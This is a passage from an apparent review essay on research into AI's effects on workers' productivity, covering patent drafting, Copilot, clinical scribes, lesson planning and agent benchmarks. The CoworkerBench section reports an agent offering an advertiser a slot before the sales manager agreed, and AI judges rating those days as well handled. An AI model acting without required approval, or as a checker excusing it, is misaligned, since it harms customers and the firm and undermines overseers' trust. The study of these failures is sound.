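At the end of the three months, everyone did one more task, without AI. They had to correct a patent draft that the researchers had filled with mistakes, a job lawyers call redlining, and comment on its strengths and weaknesses. Attorneys look for mistakes such as the words "must" and "essential", which can accidentally narrow a patent's protection. Senior lawyers do a lot of this kind of review. It also matters for anyone who uses AI, because lawyers remain responsible for the accuracy of what they file, according to US Patent and Trademark Office guidance described in *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience* (Nordqvist, 2026).

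Seniors who had used the tool scored 0.45 standard deviations higher than seniors who had not. Juniors showed no average gain, but more of them did well and more did badly. Autor told Lichtenberg that AI was a "performance equalizer, but a skill-disequalizer", because only people who already understood the work got better at it. On this view, seniors learn by judging the tool's suggestions, but juniors can't yet tell which ones are worth learning from.

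This is a reasonable theory, but the trial provides only weak evidence for it. Of the 133 lawyers, 91 completed the review task, and the completion rate was reassuringly similar in both groups. But Park notes that only 24 of the 91 were juniors, and seven of those had worked without the tool. By a rough calculation, comparing 17 people with seven gives a margin of error of about 0.9 standard deviations either way, so the juniors could have gained as much as the seniors did, or lost that much. For the seniors, the margin is about 0.5, so even their gain is borderline in a simple comparison. An analysis that adjusts for firm and experience may be more precise.

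There are two other possible explanations for the seniors' gain. AI wrote the faulty draft, so seniors who had used AI for three months may have learned to spot the typical mistakes of AI writing, a useful skill but a narrower one than legal judgment. The lawyers also had four hours in total for the second draft and the review, so those who drafted faster with AI may have had more time left to find mistakes.

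The Minnesota students still benefited from AI after they lost access to it, while the junior attorneys on average did not. These results may not conflict. The students studied a set of rules with AI and applied the same rules an hour or two later. The attorneys used AI in their daily work for months and then reviewed a new document. AI may help people understand the material they are working on without improving their work on later cases.

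### How much of the improvement comes from the models

| | GPT-4 trial | Retrieval and reasoning trial | Legal reasoning trial | Patent trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When | Summer 2023 | Published 2025 | Autumn 2025 | May 2025 to February 2026 |
| Participants | 59 law students | Upper-level law students | Second- and third-year law students | 133 patent attorneys |
| AI tool | GPT-4 chat | Vincent AI or o1-preview | Gemini 2.5 Pro | InFlow |
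| Work | Four tasks with limits of one to five hours | Six tasks | One assignment in three hours | Two drafts and a review in up to six hours |
| Quality with AI | Clearly better on one task of four | Better with both tools | Better summaries, mixed results from revision | Better drafts at both tests |

The apparent shift from saving time in the earlier trials to improving the work in the later ones looks smaller when the results are put in the same units. In the 2023 trial, GPT-4 raised the average grade for contracts by about 0.43 standard deviations and for complaints by about 0.29. The patent attorneys' gains of 0.34 and 0.38, with much newer models, fall between those. Descriptions of the 2023 results as "slight" partly reflect the narrow range of law school grades.

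That comparison isn't exact either. Weaker students gained most from GPT-4, so experienced attorneys would probably gain less than students from the same tool. If newer models help professionals as much as GPT-4 helped students on the tasks where it helped most, the models have probably improved. Patent drafting is also specialised work, and a general chatbot from 2023 might have done badly at it.

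The trials also used different graders, with law professors marking the students' work against their school's standards and practising patent lawyers marking the attorneys' work. Different patent graders' marks for the same draft had a correlation of 0.47 to 0.59, little better than among graders in the early ChatGPT writing trial. Inconsistent marking makes the same gain look smaller in standard deviations, so the marking may explain part of any difference between the trials' results.

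The best evidence that the choice of model matters is the change in results on complex tasks between the two student trials. GPT-4 did not improve the client memo in 2023, whereas the newer tools helped particularly with letters and complaint analysis. But the later trial also used new tasks, and its students may have had more practice with chatbots. Vincent's results show that access to the right sources can matter as much as a new model, at least for avoiding invented cases. It is therefore hard to say how much of the improvement came from the models' reasoning and how much from the sources, tasks and users.

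Researchers could isolate the effect of a newer model by randomly assigning similar lawyers to an old model or a new one, with the same tasks and graders. Schwarcz and his colleagues came closest to this when they compared two tools, but the tools differed in design as well as in the underlying model.

Better models may help less in practice than in trials. AI as Normal Technology argues that organisations adopt AI more slowly than its abilities improve. Its report on the legal industry says that stronger models have not yet made legal products more reliable. Firms need time to change how they work and to train their staff. The report also warns that AI could make legal documents cheaper to produce without helping clients get the results they want. If both sides in a lawsuit can write twice as many motions, neither is better off and the court has more to read.

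## Email, meetings, clinical notes and other administrative work

Researchers usually measure how long email, meetings and record-keeping take, and know much less about how well people do them. These tasks support other jobs, and unlike the work of patent attorneys, most administrative work does not produce documents that peers can grade.

### Six months with Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot puts a language model inside programs that office workers already use. In Outlook, it can summarise a long email thread, flag messages that need an answer and draft replies. In Teams, it can turn a video meeting's transcript into a summary and a to-do list.

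Dillon and colleagues ran their trial at 66 firms between September 2023 and October 2024, when Microsoft would sell a firm at most 300 licences. Each firm signed up at least twice as many workers as it had licences for the trial, and those licences were assigned at random for six months. Software logs recorded what the 7,137 workers did in Outlook, Teams and Word, starting several months before the trial. Microsoft's marketing team recruited the firms, and three of the four researchers worked for Microsoft, though Dillon and colleagues state that they had full discretion over the results.

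Before the trial, the average worker spent 11.7 hours a week on email, more than a quarter of a typical working week. Access to Copilot cut this by about 1.4 hours, or 12%, according to the updated results summarised in Collab365 Spaces' *Study finds Copilot users spend about two fewer hours a week*. The estimated reduction from using Copilot is now about two hours, or 17%, down from 3.6 hours, because the update counts everyone who used it in the second half of the trial, about 80% of those with access, rather than only regular users.

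People with access answered as many email threads as before and no more slowly, so they were not simply neglecting their inboxes. The table shows the effect of access from the first version of the paper, where the email saving was 1.3 hours.

| Weekly measure | Before the trial | Change with access |
|---|---|---|
| Time on email | 11.7 hours | 1.3 hours less |
| Email outside working hours | 2.2 hours | 18 minutes less |
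| Blocks of at least 30 minutes without email | 26.2 hours | 1.4 hours more |
| Email threads answered | 13.6 | no detectable change |
| Time in Teams meetings | 5.2 hours | no detectable change |
| Time in Word (regular users) | 1.6 hours | no detectable change |
| Documents completed (regular Word users) | 0.8 | no detectable change |

The email saving may be smaller than it looks. The researchers counted someone as doing email until 15 minutes had passed without them opening another message, so a person who glanced at a new message every ten minutes while planning a budget would count as doing email the whole time. People with Copilot did their email in fewer sessions, which alone would lower the total. An earlier write-up of the same experiment, *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), used a narrower measure, the time people spent reading email, and found that access to Copilot cut it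 by only about 12 minutes a week. Reading is one part of handling email, and fewer interruptions have some value in themselves, but it is doubtful that Copilot removed 1.4 hours of actual effort.

### Why meetings did not change

Workers used Copilot more in Teams than in any other program, yet they spent as long in meetings as before. Dillon and colleagues think this is mainly because changing a meeting takes coordination. People can change how they handle their own email without asking permission, but shortening or dropping a meeting requires the other people to agree, and the typical worker with Copilot had only one close colleague who also had it. People usually can't decide by themselves to take charge of more documents either.

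Copilot may also have made meetings more useful, so that people moved other work, such as brainstorming, into them and the total time stayed the same. But that would probably have changed the kinds of meetings people attended, which barely changed. Copilot may also have made meetings less tiring without making them shorter, for example by freeing people from taking notes.

The evidence for the coordination explanation is indirect. The half of the sample with more colleagues who had Copilot did not change their meetings any more than the other half did. But even in that half, only 37% of close colleagues had the tool on average, so the comparison could easily have missed an effect. Microsoft's *The next measure of AI momentum is work transformed* (2026) reports over 30 million paid Copilot seats, so researchers could now study teams in which everyone has one.

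Documents with several authors are a partial exception. People with access to Copilot finished them about 42 hours sooner, where the average time from start to finish was 12 days. Documents with a single author took as long as before. Dillon and colleagues suggest that people were more comfortable using AI to keep up with co-authors' edits than to draft text. This still fits their explanation, because people can catch up on edits on their own.

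About 55% of people with a Copilot licence used it in the first weeks, and about 37% used it in a typical week of the last two months. The average worker used it in 6% of weeks at one firm and 75% at another. A worker's firm predicted their use better than the time they had previously spent on email, meetings and documents, which suggests that training or management mattered. Staff at an American state transport department rated Copilot less useful after trying it, according to *Persona Migration and Expectation Recalibration in Generative AI Adoption* (2026).

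### More actions in Word

Collab365 Spaces' *Study of millions of Copilot Chat sessions* describes a later Microsoft Research study that seems to show a bigger change. In its difference-in-differences analysis, heavy users, who used the AI more than 100 times in 20 weeks, took 21.2% more actions in productivity programs such as Word and 7.1% more in communication programs.

*Abstracting Cross-Domain Action Sequences into Interpretable Workflows* (2026) analyses what people do in Word before and after they use its AI tool. The logs it uses record about 2,000 kinds of action, such as pasting a paragraph or deleting a sentence, but none of the text. Researchers can therefore see that someone deleted something but not whether the document improved.

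A count of actions measures activity, and rework can raise it. If Copilot writes a good summary, the user changes a word and sends it. If the summary is poor, the user takes many more actions to delete half of it, paste in paragraphs from an old report and reformat the page. Collab365 Spaces also reports that people in many occupations often used Copilot's chat to refine existing content, which takes many clicks whether or not readers notice the difference. Conversely, a tool that wrote a whole report from one request would save a great deal of time but lower the count.

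Selecting heavy users creates another problem. Someone who has to produce a long report in March will open both Word and Copilot more often that month, and difference-in-differences can't separate the extra workload from the tool's effect. In the randomized trial, which avoids this problem, time in Word and the number of documents completed rose only slightly, and both increases could be due to chance. But most people in that trial used Copilot less often and had an earlier version. Heavy users may be getting more done now, but the 21% rise in actions is poor evidence of how much.

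### Clinical notes written from the conversation

Doctors have to write up each visit, and many finish their notes in the evening. AI scribes record and transcribe the conversation with the patient and draft a note, which the doctor then checks and corrects.

The best evidence in the review *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* comes from two randomized trials. One, by Lukac and colleagues, assigned 238 outpatient physicians in 14 specialties to work with DAX Copilot (a different product from Microsoft's office assistant), with its rival Nabla, or as usual. On a 0-to-400 scale of how demanding the work felt, scores fell by 39.9 points with DAX Copilot and 31.7 with Nabla. Physicians also reported less exhaustion. With about 80 people in each group, the eight-point difference is too small to show that one product is better.

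These scores reflect how the work felt to physicians who knew whether they had the tool. The evidence on time is weaker. The reviewers pooled the studies that measured it and found that AI scribes reduced documentation time by 0.24 standard deviations, a small effect, with a margin of error running from a very large saving to a moderate loss. They rate the certainty of this result as low. A hospital cannot reliably use this estimate to predict how many minutes a day it would save per doctor.

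A simulation helps explain why time savings are hard to measure. In *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation*, primary care providers spent 36.3% of a simulated visit on documentation without AI and 11.2% with it. If everything else had taken as long as before, visits would have been more than a quarter shorter. Visits were shorter on average, but the difference could have been due to chance, and providers spent extra time reviewing and editing the AI's notes. The simulation may have been too small to detect a real saving, or checking the notes and talking to the patient may have filled much of the time that typing used to take.

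In earlier research, doctors who used an AI scribe for most of their notes tended to save the most time, according to *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*. Studies typically set the threshold for high use at 60% to 70% of notes. But doctors presumably keep using a scribe when it suits the kind of visits they have, so a clinic that required every doctor to use one for 70% of notes should expect smaller savings.

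The results for burnout are encouraging but uncertain. *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* covers 263 clinicians at six health systems. After 30 days with a scribe, the share with burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8%, and clinicians spent less time on notes after hours. The study had no comparison group, and novelty could account for some of the improvement over such a short period. When the reviewers pooled studies of burnout, the range in which a new study's result would probably fall included no improvement.

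A hospital may find an AI note-writing tool that makes doctors feel less worn out worth paying for even if they spend as long on each note, particularly if fewer of them leave.

### Draft replies to patients

Patients increasingly send their doctors questions through online portals, and some hospitals now have AI draft an answer for the doctor to edit. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication* compares 25 physicians who got the drafts immediately, 27 who got them later and 70 who never did. The median time spent reading a message rose from 26 to 31 seconds among physicians who got the drafts immediately, and from 21 to 22 seconds over the same period among those who never got them.

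*A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* reports that, across all 10,679 replies, AI drafts were associated with significantly longer reading times and significantly longer replies, but no change in the time physicians took to reply. Reading presumably took longer because physicians had to read the AI's draft as well as the patient's message. The drafts may not explain the whole increase, though, because reading time also rose from 25 to 29 seconds in the second period among physicians who got drafts later and apparently had none yet.

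*AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* breaks down the time spent in more detail. The figures are medians, so the columns do not add up exactly.

| How the clinician replied | Reading, before starting to reply | Writing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Started from a blank page | 34 seconds | 88 seconds | 157 seconds |
| Kept more than 10% of the draft | 53 seconds | 74 seconds | 153 seconds |
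| Kept less than 10% of the draft | 54 seconds | 100 seconds | 171 seconds |

Clinicians who used a draft spent 19 seconds longer reading and 14 seconds less writing than those who started from scratch, and the difference in total time was not statistically significant. Clinicians who opened a draft and discarded most of it took longer than either group. Clinicians chose when to use the drafts, and they may have started from scratch when the answer was easy.

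Some physicians in the earlier study liked the drafts for giving them a starting point and a more sympathetic tone, while others found the tone too nice and complained that the drafts kept steering patients towards an appointment. In the examples of their edits, physicians kept the pleasantries and rewrote the substance, so the AI was saving them the part of the message that takes the least thought.

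*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies to patient messages. It reports that few clinicians in real-world pilots used the drafts, and those who did nearly always edited them. Measured time savings were inconsistent, though many clinicians felt less burdened. The pilots often used GPT-4. Newer models with access to more of the patient's record should write better drafts, but clinicians will still have to read them.

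### Lesson plans in English schools

The evidence of time savings is clearer for teachers. *ChatGPT in lesson preparation* (Roy, Poet and colleagues, 2024) reports a ten-week trial in the summer term of 2024 with 259 science teachers who taught pupils aged 11 to 13 at 68 English secondary schools. The researchers randomly assigned schools to use ChatGPT or not. They gave 129 teachers ChatGPT and an online guide to using it well (Education Endowment Foundation, *Could using ChatGPT and guide cut teachers' planning time?*), and asked the others to prepare their lessons without generative AI.

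Teachers with ChatGPT spent 56.2 minutes a week preparing these lessons, compared with 81.5 minutes for the others, a saving of 25.3 minutes (31%). The trial, run by the National Foundation for Educational Research and reported in *ChatGPT for lesson planning and preparation*, found no evidence of a difference in the quality of the lesson resources. Teachers used ChatGPT selectively, for jobs such as writing questions and quizzes.

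Teachers might save more time now, because this early trial used GPT-3.5, which was free at the time and is far weaker than today's models. But the trial banned AI in the comparison group, so it measured what ChatGPT adds for teachers who would otherwise use no AI. By August 2024, 57% of teachers already used some kind of AI tool for school work, according to a survey cited in Poet and Aston's *Teachers' use of ChatGPT in lesson preparation can save time*. A school that buys a tool for its staff today would gain less than 31% to the extent that they already use one.

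The saving is also only about 1% of a 40-hour week, though teachers usually prepare lessons for other year groups and may save time on those too.

### When a draft is worth having

An AI draft can't save more time than the writing would have taken. In the study that timed clinicians' messages, short replies took a median of 43 seconds to write and long ones 145 seconds. Reading a draft added about 19 seconds, which offsets nearly half of the possible saving on a short reply and about an eighth on a long one. Much of a doctor's correspondence is short replies. Lesson plans and visit notes require far more writing, so AI drafts could save more time on them, even after checking.

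Checking AI-generated text takes less time when the person already knows what it should contain. A doctor who has just seen the patient can compare the note with their memory of the conversation, and a science teacher can quickly spot a wrong answer in a quiz. But someone who asks Copilot to summarise 30 unread emails can only check the summary by reading the emails, which would cancel the time saved. People with Copilot probably saved time on email partly by trusting its summaries. The logs don't record what they missed, though missing something in an office email often does little harm, because a colleague who needs an answer will write again.

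How carefully an AI draft needs to be checked also depends on who will use it. A teacher can check her own lesson plan quickly because she can correct a bad question in class. A patient may act on a wrong answer without knowing it is wrong, so clinicians have good reason to edit nearly every draft. An error in a clinical note can mislead another doctor months later, when nobody remembers the visit.

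AI can also take up readers' time. It made replies to patients longer, and if it does the same to office email, colleagues will have more to read. The Copilot trial compared people with licences to colleagues at the same firm without them, so extra reading time for those colleagues would make the tool look better. About one colleague in eight held a licence in 2024, so the extra reading would hardly have mattered then. It could matter a good deal in a company where everyone drafts email with AI.

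## AI agents that carry out whole office tasks

A manager who hands a market report to an AI agent still has to explain what she wants, wait, read the result and, if it isn't good enough, fix it or start again. Using the agent saves her time only if these steps take less time than writing the report herself.

### When delegating saves time

Delegating saves a person time if

*time to specify + time to check + (chance of failure × time to redo) < time to do the task*

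Waiting belongs in the sum only if the person can't get on with something else.

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, used nearly the same formula to estimate what OpenAI's models could save professionals. People with an average of 14 years' experience based GDPval's 1,320 tasks, which cover 44 occupations, on their own work. Other experts then compared unlabeled answers from a professional and a model and chose the better one. For 220 of the tasks, professionals estimated that they needed 404 minutes on average, and experts took 109 minutes to assess a model's answer. The researchers counted a model's answer as a failure if it did not win the comparison, and assumed the user would then do the whole task alone.

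| Minutes per task | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of failure | 87.5% | 61% |
| Model's running time | 1 | 4.5 |
| Checking | 109 | 109 |
| Redoing (chance of failure × 404) | 354 | 246 |
| Total with AI | 464 | 360 |
| Doing the task without AI | 404 | 404 |

A professional would have lost an hour per task with GPT-4o and saved 44 minutes with GPT-5. These totals leave out preparation time, because the tasks came with detailed instructions and the right files. Someone who spent 44 minutes preparing those would have saved nothing with GPT-5. When the researchers cut the instructions by more than half, GPT-5 had to work out more for itself and did worse, so the time saved on writing instructions was spent redoing the work.

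If failure means starting from scratch, delegating saves time only when the agent's chance of success is greater than the share of the task's time spent specifying and checking. In GDPval, checking alone takes 27% of the time. Newer models succeed much more often than that. *GDPVAL* (Arora, 2025) gives GPT-5.2's win rate as 70.9%, which would cut the task time from 404 minutes to about 227. Better models help less and less after that, because even one that never failed would leave 109 minutes of checking. A professional could therefore complete at most 3.7 times as many tasks, and could exceed that limit only by checking faster or checking less.

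The formula understates the models' value by treating every losing answer as work to be redone. Experts who looked again at GPT-5's losing answers most often called them acceptable but weaker than the professional's, and repairing such work takes less time than starting over. The formula also overstates the models' value, because it assumes that the person checking notices every failure, which the Boston consultants did not. About 3% of the losing answers were catastrophic failures, such as a wrong diagnosis. The formula counts each of these only as the time needed to redo the task, though the harm could be far greater.

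Waiting for agents matters less as they get quicker. OpenAI's September 2026 launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model takes about 40 minutes per task on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating computer programs, compared with about 75 minutes for its predecessor, which scored lower. *OmegaUse-OfficeVal* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) puts the median OSWorld 2.0 task at 1.6 hours for a skilled person.

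### An agent for Taobao's customers

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, tested an agent on real customers at Taobao, where Ni and colleagues had found that an AI assistant shortened chats by about 1%. The trial ran for 17 days in August 2024 with 647 support workers, and the company randomly chose 302 of them to supervise the agent. The agent handled only standard requests, which made up 5.8% of all chats, and its supervisors handled the rest themselves. An algorithm called in the worker when a request was too hard for the agent or the customer sounded annoyed, and workers could also take over at any time.

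Across all their chats, workers with the agent finished about 3% faster, with no detectable change in ratings or repeat contacts. Chats the agent was eligible to handle were about 15% shorter, but customers rated them 0.41 points lower on a five-point scale. Customers were no more likely to come back with the same problem within seven days, although repeat contacts rose significantly when the researchers analysed the data by hour instead of by day.

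In 65% of the agent's chats, a worker eventually took over. Wang and colleagues compared each chat with a similar one that a worker without the agent had handled from start to finish. They report log differences as percentages, which overstates the largest time saving (which they give as 64.6%), so the table converts them to true percentages.

| How the chat went | Share of agent's chats | Length | Rating | Repeat contacts |
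|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent finished it alone | 35% | 48% shorter | down 0.86 | no detectable change |
| Algorithm called the worker because the request was too hard | 44% | 21% longer | no detectable change | no detectable change |
| Worker chose to take over | 12% | 10% longer | down 0.52 | down 3 points, could be chance |
| Algorithm called the worker because the customer was annoyed | 9% | 50% longer | down 0.93 | up 6 points |

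When the request was too hard, the worker could rescue the chat by spending extra time, but annoyed customers stayed annoyed. Workers who took over those customers' chats sent fewer messages and did less to find out what was wrong or offer a solution. Wang and colleagues think these workers had given up because they expected nothing to help. The workers may also have had less left to say, because the algorithm tended to detect annoyance late in a chat.

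These comparisons are weaker evidence than the overall results because workers were given the agent at random, but the customer's behaviour helped determine which row a chat fell into. Someone annoyed enough to set off the algorithm would probably have given a human worker a poor rating too, so the agent caused only part of the 0.93-point drop. The same problem makes the low ratings in the first row more convincing, because the chats that the agent finished alone were presumably the easy ones, and customers still rated them much lower.

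The agent also seems to have helped in chats where it was not used. These became 1.8% shorter, and their ratings rose by 0.09 points, apparently because workers switched away from them less often. They made up 94% of the work, so they probably account for most of the overall time saving.

It is unclear how much this raised productivity. A chat's length is not the same as the time a worker spends on it, and supervising the agent takes time even when nothing goes wrong. Workers had no more chats open at once than before, so 3% shorter chats would let each of them serve about 3% more customers at most. An agent that could take on a third of the requests might raise productivity far more, and today's models could probably handle many requests that the 2024 system could not. Taobao would also have to decide who should supervise the agent. Dedicated supervisors might step in sooner, but they would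 spend their days with customers the agent had already failed to help.

Very few firms have run trials like this one, and Wang and colleagues still called the evidence scarce in May 2026. In *When AI Decides*, Fang, Yuan and Zhang describe a randomized experiment with nearly a million customers of an e-commerce platform. An AI agent offered some customers a partial refund without a return, while the others had to send the goods back for a full refund. The experiment can show how customers respond, but it doesn't measure how much staff get done, because it randomized customers and changed the refund policy along with who made the decision. The Tuck School of Business reports that the payments company Klarna replaced most of its customer service staff with AI in 2024 and later brought people back. Klarna's experience is a useful warning, but there was no comparison group. Firms now use much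 stronger agents than Taobao's, so the best field evidence concerns two-year-old technology.

### What the test tasks leave out

Tests of agents working alone keep up with new models much better than field trials do. Artificial Analysis (2026), for instance, found that GPT-6 Astra takes 24 steps to finish a GDPval task, compared with 45 for the model before it. But the tasks in these tests are tidier than real work. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a review for the research group Epoch AI, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect AI to become more useful in practice as scores on such tests improve, but argue that even high scores would not mean AI could do a whole job.

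GDPval gives the agent the files it needs. In *WorkWorlds*, Hua and Lian (2026) measured how much that helps. They recreated a pharmaceutical company from real records and had two industry experts write eight tasks based on real events at the company. In half of the runs, the agent got the files an expert had picked for the task, typically nine. In the other half, it got every file available to an employee in the relevant job, which was 775 files for some jobs.

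Agents met 76.7% of the requirements when given the chosen files and 68.0% when they had to search for them. Almost all of the difference came from failing to find the evidence, since agents that found it did equally well either way. The test covered only eight tasks at one company, but the result bears directly on the formula because picking nine files out of 775 is part of specifying the task. In GDPval, someone had already done that. An employer can either have a person pick the files or accept more failures.

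### Freelance projects from start to finish

Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* describes a test of agents on larger jobs, made up of 240 freelance projects in 23 fields. The projects represent over 6,000 hours of professional work worth more than $140,000, or about 25 hours and nearly $600 each. Many are design work, such as floor plans, 3D models and video adverts, and some are data analysis. Human judges decide whether a client would accept the agent's work as at least equal to what a paid professional delivered.

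The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects when the test came out. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8% by July 2026, ahead of Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and GPT-5.5 at 6.3%. Longer projects were no harder for the agents than shorter ones.

By the formula, even an agent with a 15.8% success rate could save time on a 25-hour project if specifying the work and checking the result took less than four hours. That is plausible when a bad result is obvious at a glance, but some bad results are not. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to produce an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, and only someone who opened the 3D model would have seen how crude it was.

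Running the agent also costs money, and the testers allowed Fable 5 to spend up to $150 per project. If it had spent that much every time, each accepted project would have cost about $950, more than the average professional's fee. The true figure is lower because the testers set the limit so that most projects would not reach it. Neither figure includes the client's time.

Zhou and colleagues tested five Chinese models on more ordinary office work, using 100 tasks with documents, slides and spreadsheets that took people 2.3 hours on average. The best model scored 17.9, compared with 27.8 for people, though every model was faster and cheaper. They did not test the strongest American models, which would probably have done better. Half of the tasks had an estimated market price of about $5 or less. At that price, ten minutes of a manager's checking could cost more than paying a junior to do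 the work.

### A working day among colleagues

*CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, November 2026) gave AI agents a job in a simulated company for a day. AI models played their coworkers, and work arrived by email, chat and calendar. The tasks themselves were easy, but it was hard to know whose approval to get, what to tell a customer and what to keep quiet about.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best of the eleven models. It got everything right on 68.2% of single attempts. Given three attempts at each task, it succeeded at least once on 84.0% of the tasks but all three times on only 50.0%. On average, the agents met 92.8% of the requirements they could meet on their own with what they were given, and 61.3% of those that called for discretion or fairness towards colleagues.

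In one task, the agent managed the programme schedule at a television station after a network broadcast had displaced a local show. GPT-6.2 Astra updated the listings and told the right people, but on two of its three attempts it offered an advertiser a replacement slot before the sales manager had agreed. The station cannot take back an email that a customer has already read, so the harm from this kind of failure has little to do with how long the task takes.

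Unusually, the researchers also had 54 business and finance professionals do the agent's job. In one part of the study, 21 of them worked through the same eight days, and on half of the days they used a chat assistant that could act for them.

| Same eight days | Requirements met | Days with everything right |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 39.6% | 6.2% |
| People with the assistant | 59.6% | 24.4% |
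| GPT-6.2 Astra alone | 79.1% | 54.0% |

The effect of the assistant is the more reliable result, because the same people worked with and without it under the same conditions. With it, they got much more right in the same simulated day. The gap between people and the agent is less informative. Some conditions favored the agent. The participants were new to the company, and the clock ran at eight times normal speed, so a working day lasted up to an hour. Each of the agent's steps took the same simulated time, however much it had to read. But the researchers had kept only tasks that at least one of four models had failed, which lowers the agents' scores. Even so, the average agent did about as well as the participants on discretion.

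Nobody supervised the agents, so CoworkerBench can't show how much of a person's time an agent would free. A supervisor would have had to read the email to the advertiser before it went out, and know that the sales manager had not yet agreed, to stop the offer. Someone who follows the work that closely is doing a good part of it. Only two of the 55 people who answered the final survey said they would trust an AI to do such a day's work unchecked.

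### Handing over the checking as well

Firms could avoid much of this cost if another AI did the checking. The Center for AI Safety tried this on the freelance projects. Its AI judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, two to three times the share that human judges accepted. To judge the work properly, the AI had to open it in professional design software, which the agents were bad at.

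Barres and colleagues had five models read records of the simulated workdays and judge whether the agent had handled each day well. Four of the five flagged fewer than half of the days that had gone wrong. All five read the two days with the unapproved offer three times each and judged both well handled every time. Some described the offer and defended it.

AI did far better when it had a list of what to look for. Given the specific requirements for each day, the model that graded the runs matched the agreed verdict of two human reviewers on 97.8% of them. But people had to decide what each task required, and several rounds of reviewers then tested whether those requirements were fair. A firm could write such a list once and reuse it for a weekly job, but for a one-off report, writing the list would probably take as long as checking the report.

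## Which workers gain, and what they keep without the tool

Several trials found that AI helped the least skilled people most, even though checking an AI model's work requires knowing the job well enough to notice what is wrong or missing. The resulting narrowing of the gap between weaker and stronger workers is called skill levelling. Support novices gained far more than veterans, and ChatGPT narrowed the spread of grades in Noy and Zhang's writing trial. On the shoe-development tasks at BCG, consultants who had started in the lower half improved by 43% with GPT-4, and those in the upper half by 17%. Those two figures compare people with their own earlier scores, so some of the difference is probably due to luck in the earlier scores.

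### Why weaker workers might gain most, or least

*Verified, not generated* (2026) argues that AI narrowed the gap between weaker and stronger users only in settings where it supplied expertise the weaker users lacked, as the support assistant did for novices, or handled tasks it was reliably good at. Where AI widened gaps or did harm, users had to decide for themselves what to accept. According to the review *Generative AI Use in Entrepreneurship* (2026), experts have less room to improve but are better at judging and adapting what the AI produces.

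A made-up example shows how either novices or experts could gain more from a tool. Suppose that, without it, a novice gets half of a set of questions right and an expert gets 80%. The novice copies the tool's answers. The expert recognises the tool's wrong answers and works those questions out alone, getting 80% of them right.

| | Tool right 90% of the time | Tool right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
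| Novice with the tool | 90% (up 40 points) | 40% (down 10 points) |
| Expert with the tool | 98% (up 18 points) | 88% (up 8 points) |

Good AI tools narrow the performance gap between workers, and poor ones widen it. Even experts miss some of the tools' mistakes, as when some BCG consultants using AI chose the wrong brand.

### A business problem for people with different schooling

Trials inside a company provide little evidence about people with different levels of education, because the employer has already sorted them. For *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,174 adults aged 25 to 45 in Argentina. The less educated group had finished high school and completed less than half of a degree, if any, while the more educated group had completed more than half.

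Participants received an email from a fictional boss about a problem at a café, a food delivery service or an appliance shop. They read a short report with a chart and a table, then wrote back with a diagnosis and a solution. Half of them, chosen at random, could use a GPT-4.1 assistant that already had the report. Participants could earn up to about $18 for good answers. Immediately afterwards, everyone worked without AI to explain the cause of the problem again and answer two multiple-choice questions about the case.

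The table gives scores in standard deviations above the average for less educated people without AI.

| | Less educated | More educated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task, without AI | 0 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Task, with AI | 1.24 | 1.38 | 0.14 |
| Follow-up, never had AI | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Follow-up, had AI for the task | 0.17 | 0.37 | 0.20 |

Access to the assistant closed three-quarters of the performance gap on the task between more and less educated people, and the remaining gap of 0.14 could be due to chance. Less educated people with AI did far better than more educated people without it. The assistant did not even out speed. More educated people saved about a minute and a half out of ten minutes, and less educated people saved about a minute, though this difference could also be due to chance.

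The gap closed partly because 64% of those who used the assistant pasted its text in full. More and less educated participants sent it about the same number of messages, but the more educated gave more detailed instructions and were ten percentage points less likely to paste the whole answer. GPT-5-mini, an AI model, graded the emails, which could have inflated the gains if it favored AI prose. Two economics students graded a tenth of the emails by hand, without knowing who had used AI, and gave similar marks.

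In the follow-up, less educated participants kept a small part of the advantage the assistant had given them, and more educated participants did no worse for having used it. Cruces and colleagues call this carry-over rather than learning, because the questions were about the same case and participants could have answered them by remembering what the assistant had said. Among people who got a lot of help from the assistant, slow and fast workers wrote equally good emails, but the slower ones scored 0.67 standard deviations higher in the follow-up. The slower workers may simply have been more conscientious and remembered more, though the difference remained after adjusting for education, age and work experience.

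### Skill with the tool itself

Schooling may matter less than knowing how to use AI. In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, Anand and Idan (2026) asked 179 students at Texas A&M University, mostly engineering undergraduates, to spend at least three hours a day for three days studying how language models work. One group could use only the free version of ChatGPT, and the other could use anything except a language model. Students could bring a page of notes to the final test, on which the ChatGPT group earned 56% of the points and the other group 48%.

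Skill in writing prompts and in filtering and checking the answers predicted who gained more from ChatGPT, but grades and earlier knowledge of the subject did not. Beginners with this skill gained the most, and much more than beginners without it. An extra hour of study a day made no difference. A roadmap of topics raised the beginners' average from 38% to 45%, and the roadmap seemed to help most where AI skill was lowest, though both roadmap results could be chance.

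The finding is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. The paper first lists AI skill among students' self-ratings, then describes it as inferred from their behaviour, so it is unclear what the researchers measured. The subject was language models, and students who are good with ChatGPT may just have been more interested in that subject. Twenty people dropped out of the comparison group and nine dropped out of the ChatGPT group. With about 150 left, the trial could easily have missed a real effect of grades.

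Anand and Idan recommend that firms give staff short training in these skills. That is reasonable to try, but BCG consultants who received such training were no more accurate on the brand case than those without it.

### Advice for small businesses in Kenya

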